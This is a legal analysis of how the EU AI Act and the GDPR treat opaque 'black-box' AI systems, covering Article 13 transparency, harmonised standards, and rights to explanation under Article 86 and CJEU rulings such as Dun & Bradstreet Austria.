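Under *Article 43* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the provider of a biometric system may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute for them. Otherwise a notified body must do the assessment. For AI in regulated products, the outside check under product law also covers the Act's requirements.

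National market surveillance authorities can later examine the hiring software and demand its documentation and training data. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient. For a neural network, the code may not help much, because it describes how to train and run the network, while what the network has learned is in the weights.

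Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse data on the software's performance after sale, some of which can come from deployers. The firm could record each month the share of carers who reached the top 30, and investigate if it fell. This would again let the firm detect a problem without knowing the cause.

Providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, even if they cannot prove that their system caused the harm. A provider must report as soon as it has established a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. It therefore cannot withhold a report just because its model is too complex to explain.

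If the firm retrains the network and the change counts as a substantial modification, it must repeat the conformity assessment. It doesn't have to do so for changes that it planned and documented in the original assessment. This could suit a firm that retrains its network every month, though it would have to set out in advance what may change in a model that it can't fully describe.

### What Article 13 says

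Article 13 is the requirement that might stop the firm from selling an opaque system. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a consolidated text that includes the 2026 amendment, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret their outputs and use them properly. The firm must also supply instructions for use that are complete, correct and understandable to deployers such as the supermarket.

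Many of the items required in the instructions are conditional. The instructions must always state the system's intended purpose, level of accuracy, known or foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. The two items that bear directly on black boxes are required only "where applicable". These are the system's technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that enables deployers to interpret that output.

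It isn't clear when those items are applicable. On one reading, the first item doesn't apply to a system that has no means of explaining its outputs, because there is no capability to describe. On a stricter reading, it applies whenever a deployer would need an explanation. The first reading fits the wording better, since the item concerns capabilities that a system has, not ones that it ought to have. But the main rule in paragraph 1 has no "where applicable", so a provider that leaves an item out of the instructions must still design a system whose outputs deployers can interpret.

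The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 was less detailed on explanation and stricter on one other point.

| | 2021 proposal | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to interpret the output | "Users", defined as those using the system under their authority for professional purposes | "Deployers", defined in much the same way |
| Technical capabilities for explaining the output | Not listed | Where applicable |
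| Information for interpreting the output | Not listed as a separate item | Where applicable |
| Performance for the groups on which deployers will use the system | Always | When appropriate, for specific persons or groups |
| Help with collecting, storing and interpreting logs | Not listed | Where relevant |

Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 went much further, with two passages that the final article does not contain. One defined transparency as using all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make outputs interpretable to providers and users. The other called for users to know enough about the system to explain its decisions to the people affected.

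Papers on the Act often confuse these versions. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2021 sentence about "users" as if it were the law. This can mislead readers because in everyday language a user could be almost anyone, including a job applicant, although the proposal never used the word that way. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) states that Article 13 requires systems to let users, regulators and auditors understand their "decision-making logic". The article mentions only deployers and does not refer to decision-making logic. Regulators have access to the technical documentation instead.

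*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) more accurately describes the duty as one the provider owes to the deployer. It suggests that the deployer could use the provider's information to build an explanation for the affected person. That would be sensible, but Article 13 does not clearly guarantee that the information will be good enough for this purpose. It ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, such as following the instructions and overseeing the system. The affected person's right to an explanation is in a different chapter, under Article 86.

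### Whether the Act bars black boxes

Some authors read much more into Article 13. *Complying with the EU AI Act* (2025), a paper on software that recognises hand gestures, treats explainability and interpretability as essential to the transparency of high-risk systems. If they are essential, it seems to follow that nobody may sell a system that lacks them. The argument would run as follows:

1. Article 13 requires deployers to be able to interpret the outputs of a high-risk system.
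2. Nobody can interpret an output without knowing the reasons for it.
3. A black box gives no reasons for its outputs.
4. Therefore a black box cannot comply with Article 13, and no provider may sell one for a high-risk use.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is close to the text, though it leaves out "sufficiently". The third can be challenged, because a provider can attach a separate method that produces reasons after the fact. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that such reasons often can't be trusted, at least when a system's inputs are correlated, as age and years of experience are. When two models of the same kind are trained from different random starting points, the most important factor may be age in one and experience in the other. The paper concludes that providers who rely on rankings of factors from a single model "fail to meet Art. 13(1)"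 when inputs are correlated.

That conclusion also depends on the second premise, which is the weakest part of the argument, because unstable reasons are a decisive problem only if interpretation requires reasons. The paper notes that no regulator has reviewed its legal mapping.

People interpret numbers without knowing their causes all the time. When a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance of rain, most of us have no idea which measurements produced the figure, but we know what it means and whether to take an umbrella. The figure is useful because it is calibrated. Over all the days with a forecast of 40 per cent, it rains on about 40 per cent of them. In symbols, a score s is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes,

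P(Y = 1 | s = p) = p

where Y is 1 if the event happens. If the supermarket's software is calibrated, then of every 1,000 applicants with a score of 0.40, about 400 would pass an interview. A recruiter who knows this can interpret the man's score, in the plain sense of knowing what it says about him, and can compare it with someone else's 0.65. The score is meaningful even though the network is a black box.

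By contrast, a simple, fully readable formula might give the man 73 points without anyone having worked out what that score implies about his chances. The recruiter could follow every step of the calculation and still not know what to do with the result. So knowing the reasons for an output is not always necessary or sufficient for interpreting it.

Calibration has limits too. If a quarter of all applicants would pass an interview, software that gave everyone 0.25 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. A score can also be right overall but wrong for a group. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants with a score of 0.40 took time off to care for a relative, and that 60 of them would pass. Of the other 900, 340 would pass, or about 38 per cent. The total is 400, so the score is still calibrated, but it is much too low for the carers. The remedy is to test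 the scores separately for carers, which doesn't require reasons for each score. The instructions could report the result under the item on specific groups.

The recruiter faces a more serious difficulty when she knows something about the applicant that might justify changing his ranking. She reads in his cover letter that he left work to look after his father. If the network lowered his score because of the gap in his employment, she has good grounds for moving him up. If it lowered his score because he has never worked in a shop, the letter gives her no reason to do so. Without an explanation of the score, she can't tell which is true, and she may correct for a gap that never affected it.

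This is the best case for the strict reading. Deployers must be able to use an output appropriately as well as interpret it, and the overseer's power to override it under Article 14 is more useful if she can see what the output was based on. But this shows only that reasons are useful for some decisions, which is a much weaker claim than the second premise. Knowing that the software underrates carers by 20 points on average would also help her a lot.

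The wording of Article 13 also supports this reading. It lists information "relevant to explain" an output separately from information that enables deployers "to interpret" one, which would make little sense if nobody could interpret an output without an explanation. Teodorescu and colleagues complain that the Act uses transparency, explainability and interpretability interchangeably, and fear that the ambiguity will create liability risks and deter investment. They have a point about the Act as a whole, which defines none of the three terms, but this list seems to distinguish explaining from interpreting.

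The recitals also suggest that the Act does not ban high-risk systems that cannot be fully explained. Recital 72, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes it, requires transparency to address "concerns related to opacity and complexity of certain AI systems". The equivalent recital in the 2021 proposal referred to opacity that may make some systems incomprehensible or too complex for people. In both versions the main remedy is information for the organisation using the system, which would be an odd remedy if the legislators had meant to keep incomprehensible systems off the market.

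The Act's purpose is less one-sided. Article 1, in the copy of the Act at ETO AGORA, includes promoting the uptake of AI and supporting innovation. Excluding most neural networks from hiring, credit and medical devices would frustrate both aims, and legislators who wanted so drastic a rule would probably have put it among the prohibitions in Article 5. But the same sentence of Article 1 also calls for a high level of protection of fundamental rights. Recital 59 warns that law enforcement systems that are not sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented could hamper the right to an effective remedy, a concern the Court of Justice also raised about passenger screening. And Recital 72 itself says deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works".

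Defenders of black-box systems can argue that a recruiter may understand in general how a system works, including what data it uses and what it predicts, without being able to trace an individual score. This is a fair reading of the recital, which also covers strengths, limitations and instructions. It is harder to defend in policing, where an officer may have to justify a particular suspicion to a judge.

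On balance, the Act does not bar black boxes as a class. Its text, recitals and drafting history all make more sense if opaque systems can be lawful. But Article 13 may still exclude a particular black box if deployers would need to know the reasons for its output to use that output properly, and the provider can't supply them. No court could yet have ruled on which systems this excludes, because the duties don't apply until December 2027.

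### How standards will settle what is sufficient

The harmonised standards are supposed to provide guidance on Article 13. Until they are available, a provider will find mostly restatements of the article. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, for example, begins with a requirement of "sufficient transparency", worded almost exactly as in the Act.

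The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards, including risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and national standards bodies and other interested parties comment on them at the enquiry stage. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Providers who follow the cited standard are then presumed to comply, which moves the burden of proof to the authorities.

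A cited standard might, for example, require a calibrated score and error rates for each large group of applicants. If the hiring firm supplied both, an authority that also wanted reasons would have to prove that Article 13 requires them. The firm could ignore the standard and show compliance in another way, but that would be riskier and probably more expensive. The courts would ultimately decide what the article means, but in practice most providers would treat meeting the standard as enough.

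The standards that should clarify these requirements are late. An early version of the draft prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, an entry by the Serbian standards institute (ISS). In March 2026 the institute registered a separate part on "Transparency and human oversight" (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The committee has since split those two topics as well, so there are now three drafts.

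| Draft | Subject | Known progress |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft published in Germany in August 2026, with comments until 7 October |

Part 1 went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follows Article 12 closely. Providers would have to work out which events to log and to keep reassessing that choice. The draft groups events by purpose, such as analysing hazardous situations, detecting possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and helping deployers to monitor the system. It also has rules on storage, retention, protection and privacy, and a separate section for remote biometric identification.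 ISO/IEC 24970, a related international standard on AI logging, reached its final draft at about the same time, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (June 2026).

None of this requires a provider to understand its model, so Part 1 should pose few problems for black-box systems, but Part 3 could pose more. The contents list in the German edition of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes testing for automation bias and support for the people who have to interpret outputs. It also lists retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring separately, and has a section on cases in which real-time human intervention isn't technically feasible.

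Part 2 matters most for Article 13 and is the least advanced on the public record. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development in July. Its scope, as published in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency of AI systems" for organisations in any sector. It may be hard to specify how much transparency is enough in a standard that has to suit hiring software, medical devices and border control.

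### Whether standards bodies should decide questions of value

How to measure calibration is a technical question, but whether a recruiter should also get reasons, or how far a score may underrate carers before the supermarket must be told, depends on what applicants are owed. Critics object that the EU has left such questions to private organisations.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public cannot see the minutes or find out whom its members represent. Anjinho accepted part of the premise in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry in September 2025. She wrote that the standards bodies would have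 to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones about how to protect safety and fundamental rights. She added that the Court of Justice regards harmonised standards as part of EU law.

In its reply, the European Commission defended industry's central role because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of standards. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence that industry does not dominate the committee outright, but it is limited. The Commission holds no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount also doesn't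 show who has the time and money to write the drafts.

The Commission defended the secrecy by arguing that a standard has legal effects only once it is cited, so the public's right to see the law does not extend to drafts and minutes. This is a respectable legal argument, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to influence a standard before it takes effect.

The Commission's better argument is that it has the final say on standards. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work without a vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission has also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. After the Commission cites a standard, Parliament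 and the member states can still object to it.

However, under the checklist the Commission uses for its reviews, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. It is difficult to see how a standard on transparency could do both. A test for when a system is sufficiently transparent would interpret Article 13, but without one, each provider, including the hiring firm, would again judge its own system against an undefined term.

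The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration but left open whether the arrangement is a good one. It found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still suggested ways to make the bodies' procedures more transparent.

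Delay has made the problem worse. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, to save time, a new drafting group would help finish the late drafts and they would skip the formal vote on any standard with a positive enquiry result. The enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, but where the bodies skip the vote, they will deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. A carers' organisation that objected to the draft on transparency might therefore see the first version published unchanged, and hiring firms could rely on it once the Commission had cited it.

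## The right of an affected person to an explanation

Even a strict standard on transparency would govern only what the software firm tells the supermarket. A rejected applicant who wants reasons has to rely on the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and gives many people a right to an explanation. Article 86 adds a right for decisions the GDPR does not cover, though it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet.

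### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The recitals give the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea back before EU data protection law, to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when assessing someone's behaviour.

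An organisation may still leave a significant decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, state their view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

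An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a clerk routinely approve every score. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines of 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention explanations, though Recital 71 does. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and about its expected consequences. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or the reasons for a particular decision.

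SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the result to lenders, who decide whether to lend. In December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could have been left without an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and the agency had not taken the decision. The court gave no figure for "strongly". A bank that refuses everyone below 500 points surely meets the test. It is less clear whether a bank does if its loan officers approve a third of those applicants after looking at their payslips.

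### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. A credit agency, now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had assessed her automatically and found that her credit was not good enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting" in calculating it. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but the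 agency told her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had done its duty, so CK took the city to court.

The Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the agency's answers did not seem to fit the facts. The score it had disclosed showed very good credit, yet its actual assessment had led to her being treated as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who listed the least that the agency should disclose:

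- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which it gave different data the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated using the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether its account was accurate. The list would contain other people's data.

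In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling in CK's favour.

### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice reasoned from the purpose of the right:

1. People have the right to state their view on an automated decision and to contest it.
2. They cannot make full use of that right without understanding the reasons for the decision.
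3. The information they receive must therefore let them understand those reasons.

The court derived from this "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system worked and the result it reached. The ruling largely settles the old disagreement, because a general leaflet about credit scoring would not explain CK's result.

The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form, so that people can understand which of their data the system used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also understand how the system used the data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). An organisation cannot use a calculation's complexity as a reason for refusing to explain it (paragraph 61).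 For profiling like CK's, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result (paragraph 62), which is a counterfactual explanation.

To see how these tests work, suppose the bank in the refused-loan example used the three-weight formula. The formula starts from 600 points, subtracts 40 for each missed payment and 2 for each percentage point of debt, and adds 5 for each year in the job. The applicant scored 490 and needed 500. The table compares the answers the bank could give her with this formula and with the ensemble of 500 decision trees.

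| The bank's answer | With the three-weight formula | With 500 trees |
|---|---|---|
| The score and the cut-off | Not enough: it names no data and no principle | Not enough, for the same reason |
| "We gave your data equal weighting" | False: a missed payment costs 40 points, a year in the job adds 5 | False: the effect of each fact varies from tree to tree |
| The model itself, without comment | Doubtful: it is short, but not everyone can read a formula | Not enough: it has up to 32,000 end points |
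| Every step of the calculation | Probably enough, if the bank puts the sum in plain words | Not enough: it takes up to 3,000 questions |
| A list of the data used | Probably not enough: it doesn't explain the result | Probably not enough, for the same reason |
| "With one missed payment instead of two, you would have had the loan" | Probably enough with a list of the data: she would have scored 530 | Possibly enough with a list of the data, if the bank reruns the software and finds that this is true |

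The last answer is useful to her because she can check whether she missed two payments. But a true counterfactual can leave out another factor that decided the outcome. If a different version of the software started from 620 points and took off 20 for applicants from certain postcodes, including hers, she would still score 490, or 530 with one missed payment. The bank could give her the same answer, and she would never learn that without the postcode rule she would have had 510 points and got the loan. The judgment offers some protection, since she must be able to understand which of her data the system used. It is less clear that the bank would have to tell her how much her postcode mattered.

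The court also said only that the Vienna court "could" find a counterfactual sufficient, so a bank cannot assume that a single counterfactual will always be enough.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must match what the system did, but the judgment gives the person few ways to check that it does. CK can ask for the data about her, correct any errors, and ask for the credit profile that the operator received. If that profile differs from the good score she was shown, the agency must explain the difference. But the court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum or give her a general right to test the agency's account. She noticed the contradiction only because the disclosed score was good and the operator had turned her down, and an invented explanation that fit the refusal would have been much harder to detect.

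The ruling on complexity matters most for black-box systems. A bank whose model combines 500 decision trees can't tell an applicant that nobody knows why the software refused her. It doesn't have to make the model itself readable, but it must give her a true and intelligible account of the result. If no method can produce one, the bank breaches the GDPR by using the model for such decisions. For solely automated decisions, this is closer to a ban on unexplainable systems than anything in Article 13 of the AI Act.

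### Trade secrets

Austrian law said that, as a rule, people had no right of access if this would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a member state cannot settle all conflicts between access and secrecy in advance. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. The company's interest in secrecy counts, but it should not leave the person with no information at all.

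Explanation can conflict with secrecy even when the model is simple. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that she would have scored 530 with one missed payment, 500 with debts of 25 per cent of her income, and 500 with eight years in her job instead of six. If she knows the form of the formula, she can work out that each missed payment takes off 40 points, each percentage point of debt takes off 2 and each year in the job adds 5. From her own score of 490 she can then find the starting value of 600, which completes the formula. The bank could reveal less by telling her only which changes would have got her the loan, without the points. The same three answers would reveal almost nothing about the model with 500 trees, so a company with a complex model risks less by giving counterfactuals.

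This procedure prevents a company from being the sole judge of its own secrets, as the agency had in effect claimed to be. But the applicant has to find an authority or court willing to examine the file, and she still may not see what it contains. Some courts have since acted quickly. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

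### What Article 86 adds

The GDPR right does not apply when a person makes a real contribution to the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to apply more broadly. Its text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, sets several conditions, and a claim can fail on any of them.

The claimant must be an affected person "subject to a decision" that a deployer based on a high-risk system's output. The system must be listed in Annex III, which includes software for credit scoring and sorting CVs, but the Annex III systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. A patient injured by an AI-assisted surgical robot therefore has no claim under Article 86 if the robot is high-risk only as a regulated product. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (Nizioł, 2025) argues that companies can also claim, since the article refers to "any" affected person.

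The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly, "in a way that they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As Nizioł points out, the quoted words let the person judge whether there is such harm. A rejected job applicant who believes the software discriminated against him does not have to prove it before asking for an explanation. This is sensible, because he may need the explanation to find out whether it did.

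The affected person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. EU or national law may make exceptions. The article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation | The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data; this can be a credit agency | The deployer that took the decision |
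| Which decisions | Solely automated ones, including scores on which someone else draws strongly | Any based on the system's output, even if a person decides |
| Which systems | Any that process personal data, including simple programs | High-risk AI in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
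| Limits | Restrictions in law; trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case | Exceptions and restrictions in EU or national law |
| Where both could apply | Takes priority | Fills the gaps |

Nizioł argues that Article 86 covers partly automated decisions as well as fully automated ones, because a right to learn the AI system's "role" would make little sense if the system always made the whole decision. She concludes that the right could apply to almost every decision made with a high-risk system. But it doesn't apply if the system isn't high-risk, and for some Annex III uses the provider itself may conclude that its product poses no significant risk, which leaves the affected person without the right to an explanation.

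If a bank's software automatically refuses a woman a loan, she can claim an explanation under the GDPR. If a loan officer considers her score alongside her payslips and an interview, she would need to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. The case of a job applicant whom a supermarket's software ranked 212th is harder to classify. Recruiters chose whom to interview, so the hiring process as a whole was only partly automated, but none of them opened his CV. The software alone decided his case, so he has a good argument that the GDPR already covers him.

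There also seems to be a gap between the two rights. Suppose a phone operator buys a score from a credit agency and treats it as one factor among several. The GDPR right may not apply, because the operator does not draw strongly on the score. Article 86 may not apply either, because it requires the deployer to have taken the decision, and here the agency uses the AI system but the operator takes the decision. A court could close the gap by holding that the operator also uses the system when it buys the score, but none has yet done so.

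### Whether the "main elements" include the model's reasons

Suppose the loan officer tells the woman, "I refused you because your score was 490 and your income has fallen. The score counted for more." This explains the software's role and the main elements of the officer's decision, but not why her score was 490. The most important open question about Article 86 is whether it also entitles her to an explanation of the score.

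*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the Court of Justice's interpretation in the Dun & Bradstreet case also applies to Article 86. The court interpreted the words "explanation" and "meaningful", and Article 86 uses both. BEUC also argues that the court defined the right by its purpose, and that an explanation under Article 86 must likewise enable people to exercise their other rights. On this view, an affected person should learn which data the software used, how it used them and how it reached the outcome.

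The argument from wording is weaker than it looks, because the two laws describe the quality of the explanation in similar words but differ on what the organisation has to explain. The GDPR refers to the "logic involved" in the processing, while the AI Act refers to the system's role and the elements of the decision, which a person may have taken. A deployer may also not know the model's reasons, and Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to supply information for explaining outputs only "where applicable". It would be strange to require the deployer to pass on reasons that the provider does not have to supply.

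The argument from purpose is better, because Recital 171 says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. If the score mattered most and the software had counted someone else's missed payments, the officer's answer would not help the woman find the mistake. However, Article 86 gives her fewer rights than Article 22 of the GDPR. It does not let her demand a new decision by a human or contest the old one, although other laws may.

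The best reading probably depends on how much the score counted. If it was decisive, an account of the "main elements" that leaves out the main factors behind the score is hardly meaningful. If it was one consideration among several, the officer's own reasons matter more, and it might be enough to say what the score measures and how much weight it had. But the GDPR will usually apply anyway when the score was decisive, so the main factors behind the score are least clearly required in the cases that only Article 86 covers.

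### Whether Article 86 already applies

The 2026 amendment left the text of Article 86 unchanged but made its starting date uncertain. The AI Act's provisions apply from 2 August 2026 unless Article 113 sets a different date. The amended Article 113, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has existed since August.

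The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Article 6 (Chapter III, Section 1). For the uses in Annex III, Article 6 applies only from 2 December 2027. One can argue that until then no system is legally high-risk on this ground, so the right exists but does not yet cover any system. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", that anyone can already read the list, and that the legislators could easily have included the right among the postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay it.

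Two law firms describe the amendment in ways that support different answers on when Article 86 can be used. SRD Rechtsanwälte stresses in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the general date remains in place, that the amendment postpones only particular obligations, and that companies should check each provision separately. This favours the claimant, although the firm does not discuss Article 86. Cuatrecasas writes that the new Article 113 sets the December 2027 date for the high-risk systems themselves, which would leave Article 86 nothing to apply to before then.

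The amended Article 111 gives the second view more support. It exempts the operators of older, unchanged high-risk systems from "this Regulation", not just from Chapter III. Operators include deployers, so a bank can argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 today, or even after December 2027 if it keeps its old scoring system unchanged.

Even if a court preferred the literal reading, few people would know to ask for an explanation, because the duty to tell them that a high-risk system helped to decide about them is in Article 26, which has been postponed. For now, a refused applicant would do much better to rely on the GDPR.

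### The Bulgarian cases

The Sofia District Court has nevertheless asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 several times. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the first case arose when the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria sued a phone customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees was a decision-making system covered by Article 86.

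The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists the 17 questions. Many are about ordinary consumer law, such as whether Yettel could base its compensation on the standard fee instead of the promotional one. Others directly concern the right to an explanation. The Bulgarian court asked whether a consumer may learn which algorithm calculates his bills, and whether a judge may demand "the black box data, the source code and the algorithm". It also asked whether lawyers or senior judicial officers with high moral and ethical standards must be involved when a company uses such a system.

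The case is a poor test of Article 86. Phone billing is not among the uses listed in Annex III, and software that multiplies usage by a tariff probably isn't AI under the Act, because people wrote all its rules. The customer may well deserve to know how Yettel calculated his bill, but consumer law is a more promising basis for that claim.

In July 2025 the same court sent a second request in the dispute between the same parties. The Court of Justice rejected it as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). The Bulgarian court had not given enough information about why it needed an answer or how the EU rules related to national law. The order therefore does not settle what Article 86 means.

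The third case, C-245/25, is a dispute between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes how an expert witness used software that automatically simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The software was made for a market outside the EU, so the expert adapted it to European standards and checked its results against his own knowledge. The Bulgarian court asked ten questions, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* reproduces. One is whether, given the "black box effect", the expert must give a full account of the algorithm for all calculations and assumptions, including elementary ones.

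EU Law Radar describes a dilemma. If the expert must disclose everything, courts could hardly use proprietary software, because no vendor would agree. If the expert need not, the software licence would limit what can be explained. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment suggests a middle course. The Court of Justice did not treat a complete description as a good explanation, and it let a judge examine secret material before deciding how much the other side could see. The judges in DZI could require the expert to explain the main assumptions, such as the speed of the cars and the grip of the road, and show how the result changes if those assumptions are wrong.

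The courts may never decide what Article 86 requires. EU Law Radar notes that Annex III covers AI that assists a judicial authority, and an expert witness is not one, although the risk of error is much the same whoever runs the software. Article 86 also fits badly because the judge, not the expert who used the program, makes the decision. Two of the ten questions concern whether a court can rely on provisions of the Act that do not yet apply. In May 2026, before the amendment, Smith judged in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) that neither the first Yettel case nor DZI could succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet". Both cases were then undecided, and EU Law Radar lists DZI as pending.

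### What consumer groups and companies want

BEUC asks for official guidelines on Article 86 rather than leaving its meaning to cases like these. Under the guidelines, deployers would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A deployer that thought it owed no explanation would have to give its reasons for refusing within a short, fixed time. People who received a poor or worrying explanation could then complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, which covers breaches of the Act. If the guidelines proved insufficient, BEUC would want the legislators to consider clarifying the law.

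The demand for a reasoned refusal is modest and would have helped CK, who spent years trying to get more than two words about weighting. BEUC also wants explanations to let people recognise, for example, that a system used biased data or was not properly validated, which is less realistic. The woman cannot learn either from her counterfactual, and an authority with access to the technical documentation is much better placed to find out. An individual explanation is more useful for finding mistakes in a single case, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else.

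Enforcement is another weakness. Article 99 lists the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, and Article 86 is not among them. Penalties for ignoring a request for an explanation will therefore depend largely on national law.

Deployers have the opposite worry, that they will have to explain software they did not build. Interviews reported in *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) found broad support for the AI Act, but also difficulties in getting compliance information for high-risk systems, particularly with open-source models. A bank can reduce the problem by requiring its supplier by contract to help answer requests for explanations. Small deployers have less bargaining power, but excusing them from the duty to explain would give suppliers a reason to tell them as little as possible.

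### Proposals to change Article 22 of the GDPR

The right that people can use today, under Article 22 of the GDPR, may change. Data protection authorities read the article as prohibiting certain automated decisions, with exceptions, so it protects people even if they never object. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the data omnibus, so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. A bank could then justify automatic refusals more easily, although people would still have the right to contest them.

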